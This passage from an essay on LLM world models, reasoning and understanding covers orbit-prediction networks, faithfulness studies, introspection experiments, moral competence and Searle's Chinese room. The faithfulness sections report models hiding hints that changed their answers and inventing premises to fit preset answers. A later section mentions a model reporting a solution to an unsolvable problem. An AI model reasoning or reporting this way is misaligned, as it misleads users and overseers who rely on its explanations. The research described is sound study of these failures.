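Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The test is based on the idea that a learner given only a few examples must fill in the gaps, and how it does so reveals its existing assumptions. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn to predict forces.

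The model's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law every time.

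The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path barely does, so the force can't be worked out from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the training examples. The network still failed, which is good evidence that it didn't organise what it had learned around Newton's law. It may still have learned something general about orbits, since Kepler's ellipses also predict positions very well.

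Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, it represented only roughly which bins were close together, which made it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

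Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary continuous coordinates, in a simpler setting with one fixed sun. They also varied how many past positions each network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give roughly

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. So two positions are enough, provided the network computes something equivalent to that pull.

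When a network received only two positions, a probe could read the force from its activity with an R² of about 0.999, so the network had formed something like Newton's model. When it received 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, so the model was more like Kepler's.

The networks with a longer context also predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose the best predictor would therefore have chosen a Keplerian network over a Newtonian one. The evidence that the Newtonian network represents force comes only from probes, so the network might not use the force. The force also appeared only after people who already knew Newton's laws deliberately restricted the network.

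### Larger models and new situations

Large general models have read a great deal of physics, but they may not apply a law unprompted even if they can state it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path with ten unlabelled force values and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of their answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models could use Newton's law when asked.

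In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have accepted the same further statements after each set, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

All these models are now well behind the best. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which is closer to what a world model that supports planning should make possible, but we can't tell from a score what internal structure produced that success.

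A world model gives us a reason to expect right answers in new cases. The detour results fit this because the random-walk model, which has a good map, handled detours far better than the others. But random walks also include many strange routes, so detours were less new to that model. The same problem affects a similar result in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves but one trained on championship games did not. Better evidence comes from strengthening the taxi's position signal, which improved the routes without any new training.

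Whether the map is about Manhattan *for the model* is a separate question. A computer generated the random walks from a street plan, not from real taxi rides. An invented city with the same plan could have produced exactly the same lists of directions, and so the same network. Beckmann and colleagues could match the network's inner patterns to real intersections because they had a map of Manhattan.

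## What is the difference between a right answer and one given for the right reasons?

A taxi model with a good map of Manhattan and one with a poor map can choose the same turn at the same corner for different reasons. Immanuel Kant gave the classic human example in 1785. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He might do this because it is right, or because cheats lose customers. Kant held that if the shopkeeper cares only about his trade, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

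Epistemologists, who study knowledge, make the same distinction about beliefs. Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believes he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. Her belief is true and she has excellent reasons for it, but she doesn't hold it for those reasons, so epistemologists say it is not *based* on the evidence.

We care about the difference because it affects what people do next. The shopkeeper may overcharge a tourist who will never come back, and the juror may convict an innocent man with a similar face. To find out someone's real reason, we can therefore look for a case where the good reason and the bad one lead to different actions. Most research on AI systems' reasons uses some version of this method.

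### The taking condition

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in 2014 that reasoning takes more than being moved by a premise. He imagined a depressed man who, whenever he thinks about how much fun he is having, goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man hasn't inferred the second from the first. According to Boghossian's "taking condition", a person infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it because of that.

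Critics object that this condition excludes animals and much of human thought. A dog that finds no scent on one path may run straight down the other, but it probably has no view about whether one fact supports another. People also draw most everyday conclusions without considering whether their premises support them. Boghossian answered part of this objection by limiting his account to a person's own conscious reasoning, not automatic processes in the brain. Another difficulty is that if "taking" is a further belief, the person seems to need another inference from that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end.

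Boghossian's condition requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Crispin Wright replied that we should drop this condition, and that it is enough for someone to accept the conclusion for the reason that they accept the premises. An AI system could satisfy Wright's view if the right considerations control its answer. To satisfy Boghossian's, it would also have to register that those considerations support the answer.

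### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models by planting six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

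Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so not all reasoning models have low faithfulness. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

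A keyword search found that models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers to the user. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised, though it may also be partly because answers are shorter. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn of the hint.

People also give unfaithful explanations of their choices. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Unfaithful explanations therefore don't distinguish LLMs from people, although they are less useful than faithful ones.

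Planted hints are artificial, but models' reasoning can also be unfaithful without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites cases where leading models answered "Yes" both when asked if X is greater than Y and when asked if Y is greater than X. At least one of the two arguments they gave must have been made to fit its answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt. For example, a prompt might claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. This might lead the model to look for arguments for C, find a good one and answer C because of it. The reasoning would leave out why the model looked for the argument, but the argument would still have led to the answer.

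A more direct test is to change the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. Researchers change a written step so that she buys 7 more and has 12. If the model still answers 8 without comment, the step had no effect, but if it answers 12, the step controlled the answer. The model may also point out the mistake and answer 8, as a careful reasoner should. The researchers conclude that how much the written steps matter depends on the task's difficulty.

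*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines the two approaches by counting how many of a model's written steps affect its answer, with and without a cue that suggests an answer. The cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 58 of 100 questions. In another 37, the model gave the suggested answer even without the cue. In both groups, far fewer steps affected the answer when the cue was present. The 37 cases are much like Kant's shopkeeper, since the model gave the same answer with and without the cue, but probably not on the same basis.

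A language model sometimes settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a probe could read the final answer from a model's internal activity at that point. When researchers changed this activity to favour a wrong answer, the model often wrote reasoning to match. Sometimes it invented false premises or used true premises that didn't support the answer, and often it did both.

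An answer that comes before its explanation can still have a good basis. Someone may see at once that a chess move loses the queen and explain why only afterwards. A model may likewise have worked out the answer properly inside the network, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59 and then described a method it hadn't used. So we can learn a lot from these experiments about whether to trust the written reasoning, but to find out whether the answer had a good basis, we also have to look at the mechanism that produced it.

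### Can a model report its own states?

If models could observe what happens inside them, they might be able to tell us their real reasons. Anthropic tested for this ability in experiments it announced in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method. The researchers recorded a model's activity when they asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept. They told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

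A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often. In one failed trial, researchers injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

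Follow-up studies have separated noticing an injection from naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) studied models that also accept images, including Qwen3-VL-8B.

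| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals weakened | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3% | None |

The first two rows show the best rates at any layer, and Qwen3-235B's best rates came from different layers. The studies used different settings, so the table can't be used to rank the models. In every row, though, models detected injections far more often than they could identify what was injected. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was.

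Some of the reports are unreliable. At one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen3-235B answered "yes" 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than that, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole result.

The rows for Gemma suggest that training can hide some of this ability. Developers often train models to deny that they have thoughts. When researchers weakened the activity behind refusals, Gemma reported many more injections, with some false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traced how Gemma detects injections. Features in one group of layers respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

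Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to observing one's own states. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably distinguish this from an injection. The models may only have been detecting that something was odd.

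Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could report injections accurately by checking whether the network's activity exceeds a threshold. A smoke alarm similarly detects smoke without any concept of fire. To show introspection in a strong sense, researchers would need evidence that the network represents its own states *as* its own.

A model may also be able to report a disturbance without any wider access to how its network works, because the information is easy to extract. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to say which of nine sentences they had disturbed. The base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has had no post-training, was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance came in the first layer, but only 37.7% when it came a few layers later. A simple probe found first-layer disturbances 99.1% of the time. Even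 in a network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It found that, before answering, models process information about a disturbance and regulate whether to report it, which it calls functional metacognition. This is more than a reflex, but the threshold rule could also have a second stage that controls whether the disturbance is reported.

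A state can also affect what a model does without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could still read the state where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state perfectly. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than the control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. So when a model doesn't mention an influence, we have little reason to think the influence was absent.

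None of these experiments tests Boghossian's condition directly, because noticing that someone has planted the concept of bread is very different from recognising that a premise supports a conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the wider evidence mixed. One model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to have information that an outside observer lacked, but a model's judgments about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

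### Moral answers

A chatbot that gives good moral advice closely resembles Kant's shopkeeper. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, so a model may recommend honesty because honesty matters in the case or because people tend to like that recommendation. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations).

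They call the difficulty of telling competence from imitation the "facsimile problem". Models have read the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so a good answer to one of these may only be a good copy. UAB Reporter (2026), in an interview with the paper's co-author Joshua May, describes several ways to deal with this:

- *New cases.* Testers should invent cases that models haven't read about and that tempt them towards the answer people seem to want. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
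- *New wording.* A model's verdict shouldn't depend on format, but some models have given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended.
- *Changed details.* Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not usually when you are planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should vary both kinds of detail and check that only the relevant ones change the verdict.

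These tests are clearly better than checking whether a model agrees with people, the method used in most of the studies that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed in *Beyond Verdicts*. But a model could still produce the right pattern of changes by accurately predicting what people will approve of. Testers would also need cases where the person asking won't like the right answer, just as we would learn most about the shopkeeper from customers he could safely cheat. *Beyond Verdicts* also points out that moral norms differ between cultures, a problem that no clever test case will solve.

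Zhu and Lazar note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that recent studies of moral competence have reached broadly pessimistic conclusions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that several models were worse than people at picking out morally relevant features when the case also contained irrelevant details. One of the most ambitious studies that Zhu and Lazar discuss used human-written marking guidelines to test leading models' moral reasoning in 1,000 cases. Even a high score on such a test wouldn't show that the reasons a model names determine its verdict, because a model can list a consideration without using it, much as it can write an arithmetic step that doesn't affect its answer.

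May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but allows that future ones might be. Some people use a stricter standard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model could pass every test in the *Nature* paper without meeting that standard.

### Answering for what one says

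When an engineer says that a bridge is safe, others can ask why. If a crack appears, she has to defend her claim or withdraw it, and people can blame her if she was careless. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, argues that LLMs lack this kind of standing, so their words have only derived intentionality. Unlike a map, an LLM produces new sentences to suit new contexts, but it works with meanings it doesn't own, which Tortoreto calls "semantic parasitism". Training on human judgments fits its output to norms that belong to people.

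Tortoreto compares what an LLM has learned with people's implicit beliefs, which they also pick up from experience and often can't inspect. But someone who discovers an implicit prejudice in herself can still be answerable for it, whereas a network can't. On this argument, the difference is answerability rather than consciousness or a biological brain. Tortoreto calls the gap architectural, so a system built differently could in principle close it.

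The argument is most convincing for a network that starts every conversation afresh, because it cannot stand by what it said in an earlier one. But developers also build systems that keep notes, work through long tasks and check their own results. Suppose such a system records that it has fixed a bug, runs a test the next day and finds that the bug is still there. By correcting the note and telling the user that its earlier report was wrong, the system treats its own claim as something that evidence can refute.

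Lindsey found a simple form of this in Claude Opus 4.1. Researchers inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But when they had also added the concept of bread to its internal activity before that reply, the model said the word was intentional. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, although this check also led it to claim a word that researchers had chosen. Systems sometimes fail more simply, as when a model detects that an engineering problem has no solution and still reports one.

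Tortoreto could reply that the system with the bug only keeps track of commitments. Developers and users set its standards, and the company answers for its mistakes. It is also unclear who would be answerable when thousands of copies of a model are running at once. These are good reasons not to hold such a system responsible as we would a person. But children also learn norms from others before making them their own. If making a norm one's own means keeping track of one's claims, giving reasons and correcting mistakes, these systems already do some of it. If it requires something that tracking and correcting could never supply, Tortoreto needs to explain what that is and why a new architecture would provide it.

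Answerability may also be too strict a requirement for meaning. A dog that hides from the vet seems to be afraid of the vet, even though nobody can ask it to defend a claim. Critics of the taking condition make the same point about inference in animals. Assertion may require answerability, but a creature can apparently have states that are about something without being answerable for them.

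## Can running a program be enough for meaning?

A dog's fear can be about the vet even though nobody can ask the dog to defend it, so something other than answerability must make it about the vet. Many cognitive scientists think this depends on how the dog's brain processes information. On their view, the material doesn't matter as long as the pattern of processing is the same, much as one chess program can run on very different computers. If they are right, a computer with the right program could have thoughts about vets too.

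In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind. His main example of strong AI was work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program can answer that he didn't because it has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

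### The room and the argument

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by shape alone, and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

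To people outside the room, his answers in both languages look like a native speaker's. But he knows that the English stories are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about, even though he is doing everything a computer would do to run the program. Searle concluded that running the program can't be what gives anyone an understanding of Chinese, because a computer running it has nothing that he lacks.

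Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, turned the story into a formal argument:

1. Programs are purely formal (they have only syntax).
2. Human minds have contents (they have semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that syntax is never enough for semantics. Churchland and Churchland (1990) gave this premise "90 percent of the weight" in *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply in the same issue of *Scientific American*. AI researchers were working on the hypothesis that the right processing of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce thought. Accepting premise 3 means assuming from the start that this hypothesis is false.

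Searle meant the Chinese room to support this premise, and he also gave another reason for it. Suppose that in the room he treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. He shuffles the symbols the same way whichever reading is right, so the shuffling can't be what makes them about hamburgers. The argument shows that a short run of symbols doesn't fix its own meaning. It is less convincing for the whole rule book, because a chess reading would have to make sense of every answer the rules could produce.

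Some critics attack premise 1 instead. A program on a shelf is purely formal, but a running computer is a physical machine in which some events cause others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers that makes this point: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake.

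In reply to a similar point, Searle said that a computer's hardware has physical effects, such as heat and a humming noise. He argued that if these effects included consciousness, the hardware would be responsible for it, whereas strong AI says that the hardware doesn't matter. But his reply overlooks how a program organises causes and effects inside a machine, and this organisation can be the same in silicon or in water pipes. Defenders of strong AI can say that the organisation produces meaning. Searle's thought experiment is supposed to show that it can exist without meaning.

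### Does the whole room understand?

Many critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the scrap paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

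That conclusion doesn't follow, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations to help us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one on paper. Similarly, the process the man carries out might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He said that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But critics who credit the system with understanding deny that the Chinese subsystem's knowledge is so limited, so Searle needed an argument for that claim. He also warned that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough, we would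 have to say that stomachs understand things, since we can describe digestion as information processing. Defenders of strong AI can avoid this result because they require the *right* program, and nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as a conversation in Chinese.

Searle complained that the systems reply is just an assertion that the system must understand. That is fair, since the reply includes no independent reason to think so. But his own argument depends on the claim that nothing in the room understands, and having the man memorise the rules doesn't establish that claim.

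### A mind that isn't the man's

According to a related reply, running the program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, David Cole argues for this by imagining that the people outside ask in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" or "How tall are you?" The answers won't describe Searle's breakfast or height. If the program also answers questions in Korean, those answers might express different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese. So if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, and his ignorance is no evidence about whether that other person exists.

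Searle's answer about subsystems would apply here too, and it has the same gap. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had not dealt with this reply adequately.

Cole's argument is good, but its conclusion holds only if its condition is met. Sherlock Holmes has different habits and memories from Arthur Conan Doyle, but this doesn't make Holmes a second mind in Conan Doyle's head. Likewise, a set of answers with its own biography could belong to a fictional character rather than an actual mind. GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person when instructed to, and this was not evidence that a new person had come into existence.

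### Putting the program in a robot

We learn what hamburgers are partly by seeing and eating them, so some critics suggest putting the computer in a robot, with cameras for eyes and motors for its limbs. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching symbols.

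Searle also pointed out that people who make the robot reply give up strong AI, because they add causal connections with the world to the program. If a robot would understand but the same program in a sealed room wouldn't, then the program alone is not enough for understanding.

A robot's connections to the world may still contribute to meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head passing slips of paper may be the wrong kind of connection, and that its failure doesn't show that every kind would fail. A person can see a hamburger even though no neuron in their visual system knows that its signals come from an eye. The Chinese room leaves open which connections could give symbols their meaning, a question often called the symbol grounding problem.

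### Simulating a brain

Suppose instead that the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If we deny that the computer understands the story, it seems we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replied by imagining a man in a room full of water pipes. Each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, a junction between neurons, and the man follows the program to open and close valves until the Chinese answers come out. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together do. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce meaning.

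Searle liked to compare simulated understanding with other simulations. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated fire burns nothing down. But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a program that simulates a chess player beats you at chess. According to Chalmers, a simulation of something is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Chess meets this condition and rain does not, so the comparison with storms helps Searle only if understanding is more like rain, which is the point in dispute.

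The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that similar reasoning would rule out understanding in brains too, because neurons work by changing the concentrations of chemicals, which mean nothing in themselves. Searle has to answer that we already know brains produce understanding, whereas we don't know this about pipes. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently until we learn how brains do it, but not a reason to think that pipes couldn't do it too.

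Another challenge to Searle's view is a thought experiment about replacing a brain bit by bit. A disease destroys Otto's neurons, and surgeons replace each one with a device that sends the same signals. If Otto talks and acts as before, it is hard to say when his words would stop meaning anything. Searle could say that the meaning fades gradually. But Otto would still insist that he meant what he said, and nothing in his behaviour would reveal the change.

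### Judging by behaviour

Some critics objected to Searle that we judge other people by their behaviour too. He replied that his argument concerns what understanding is, not how we detect it. He accepted behaviour as evidence, and thought that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would be right to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he held that we would no longer have a reason to do so once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

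This is a sound reply to anyone who equates understanding with behaviour. But learning about the program should change our minds only if we already accept that programs don't produce understanding, so it can't add support to the original argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly as we do, selection could not have favoured understanding over mere processing, and it is unclear why we have it. A reasonable answer is that understanding could explain how *we* manage to talk sensibly even if some other mechanism could do the same job. Similarly, propellers can get an animal-sized body into the air, but birds evolved wings because wings were what evolution had to work with.

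### The size of the rule book

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story designed to produce a particular gut reaction. He argued that it works because we imagine far too simple a program. We picture a man with some slips of paper and a book, and it seems obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. But a program that could hold any conversation would need enormous knowledge of the world and many layers of processing, which we can't picture.

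A modern LLM gives some idea of the scale. The 405 billion weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B would fill 405,000 volumes of 1,000 pages each, with 1,000 weights to a page. The model needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce each token. A man doing one multiplication every second without sleeping would take almost 13,000 years to produce one token, which might be only part of a word.

Churchland and Churchland showed how such a difference in scale can mislead us. James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their example, a critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and declares Maxwell refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. The Chinese room may seem to lack understanding for a similar reason.

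Searle rejected the comparison because physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause the effects of light, whereas formal symbols have no physical effects to discover. But a running machine does have physical effects, even if symbols in the abstract do not. Churchland and Churchland didn't believe that the room understands Chinese either; they argued only that we can't tell by looking.

Dennett also thinks that speed matters in itself, because an animal that takes years to work out that a predator is coming is not intelligent. Maudlin disagrees, and seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The point about size is better, but it only removes a reason for confidence. If a small rule book doesn't produce meaning, someone still has to explain how a big one would.

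### Is anything a computer in itself?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really runs a program. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he questioned this too. The voltages in a chip are 0s and 1s only because engineers decided which voltages should count as which. He compared computers to chairs. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it as one. If running a program is like this, it can't be a fact about the brain in the way that pumping blood is a fact about the heart.

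Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. Hilary Putnam had argued similarly that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program. As Preston points out, the claim that everything computes is separate from the claim that computing depends on an observer, and Searle considered the second more fundamental.

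Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a system must have a particular causal structure to run a program. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile, and pushing through locks it again. Suppose someone pays, pushes through and pays again while a nearby wall passes through four physical states.

| | Start | After a coin | After a push | After a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
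| Turnstile | Locked | Unlocked | Locked | Unlocked |
| Wall | w₁, labelled "locked" | w₂, labelled "unlocked" | w₃, labelled "locked" | w₄, labelled "unlocked" |

With these labels, the wall has gone through the same sequence as the turnstile. But if the person had pushed at the start instead of paying, the turnstile would have stayed locked, while the wall would have moved to w₂ anyway. To run a program, a system must satisfy a condition like this one for every state s and every input i, including inputs that it never receives:

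if the system is in a state labelled s and receives i, it moves to a state labelled δ(s, i)

Here δ is the program's rule for getting from one state to the next. The turnstile satisfies the condition and the wall doesn't.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program did on one particular run. He thinks this is enough to cause trouble because what a system *would* have done shouldn't matter. But it plainly does matter for understanding. Someone who has memorised one correct answer differs from someone who understands the subject precisely in what they would say if asked something else.

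Another difficulty is that a system's causal structure may not pick out a single program. Shagrir argues that existing theories of what it is to run a program allow one system to run several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He still held that computation depends on an observer, because someone has to treat the physical states as symbols. But he also allowed that we might discover a pattern in the brain that matches a program. That concession greatly weakens his argument, because if the pattern and its causes exist whether or not anyone looks, a defender of strong AI can drop the word "computation" and say that they produce the mind.

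Researchers find patterns of this kind in neural networks. They copied activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, and Llama answered "February". This tested what the network would do in a situation that would not otherwise have occurred. No choice of labels could make a wall pass that test. But this doesn't settle whether the activity is *about* fourteen, so the second argument leads back to the question the Chinese room raised.

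### The Chinese gym and what is inside a network

Schank's group wrote its programs by hand, with explicit information about restaurants. Neural networks learn from examples and have many units working at the same time, so Churchland and Churchland thought that the Chinese room argument didn't apply to such networks. Searle replied by replacing the room with a gym full of people who speak only English. Each person does the work of one unit in a network and passes signals to others. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands any Chinese.

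The fact that nobody in the gym understands Chinese shows very little, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it either. Churchland and Churchland also calculated how many people a gym would need to match a brain. With 10¹¹ neurons and about 10³ connections for each, it would take

10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ people,

which is more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought that such a system, if faithfully organised, would be a slow and odd kind of brain, and that we should expect it to think.

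Searle argued, more convincingly than with the gym itself, that one worker doing one step at a time can carry out any computation that many units do at once. This applies to LLMs, which are long lists of multiplications and additions. Copeland mentions research on networks that no ordinary computer could imitate, but their weights are numbers with unlimited precision. An LLM's weights have a fixed number of digits, so a man with enough paper and time could do its calculations. Neither learning nor parallel processing exempts an LLM from the Chinese room argument.

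The rule book, however, now tells the man to multiply and add instead of putting one sign next to another, and the patterns in his results may include an Othello board or a map of Manhattan. The programs Searle attacked already had stored information about restaurants, which their makers called representations, and he said that this information meant something to the programmers and nothing to the computer. Some people still think that finding structures like the board or the map refutes him. But if the man worked through Llama's calculations by hand, researchers could find the pattern for fourteen in his notes, and he would not know it was there.

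These findings do weaken the argument, though less directly. They show that "squiggle squiggle comes before squoggle squoggle" is a poor description of what happens in the room. They also make the chess reading much harder to defend, because an interpretation now has to fit a rich structure that controls the answers. But a map of Manhattan would fit an invented city with the same streets equally well. Structure can rule out most interpretations without picking out the right one, so it doesn't fully explain where meaning comes from.

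### The right causal powers

Searle held that machines can think, because we are machines and we think, though he is often read as denying this. He thought that brains cause minds through specific biological processes. For example, a substance called angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, and this firing causes some kinds of thirst. Searle inferred that anything else with a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to move a car as fast.

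Searle's view doesn't limit minds to living things. He said that Martians with different chemistry might have minds, and that whether we could build one from silicon was an open question. He ruled out only that a machine could have a mind merely by running a program. So on his view an LLM might have original intentionality, but it would be because of the physical powers of the chips.

Searle's view doesn't specify which of the brain's powers a machine would need. Churchland and Churchland noted that a brain can also smell bad when it rots, a power that an artificial mind presumably doesn't need. Searle could only mean the powers relevant to thought. But his opponents also think that a machine needs those powers, and they believe that the right organisation provides them.

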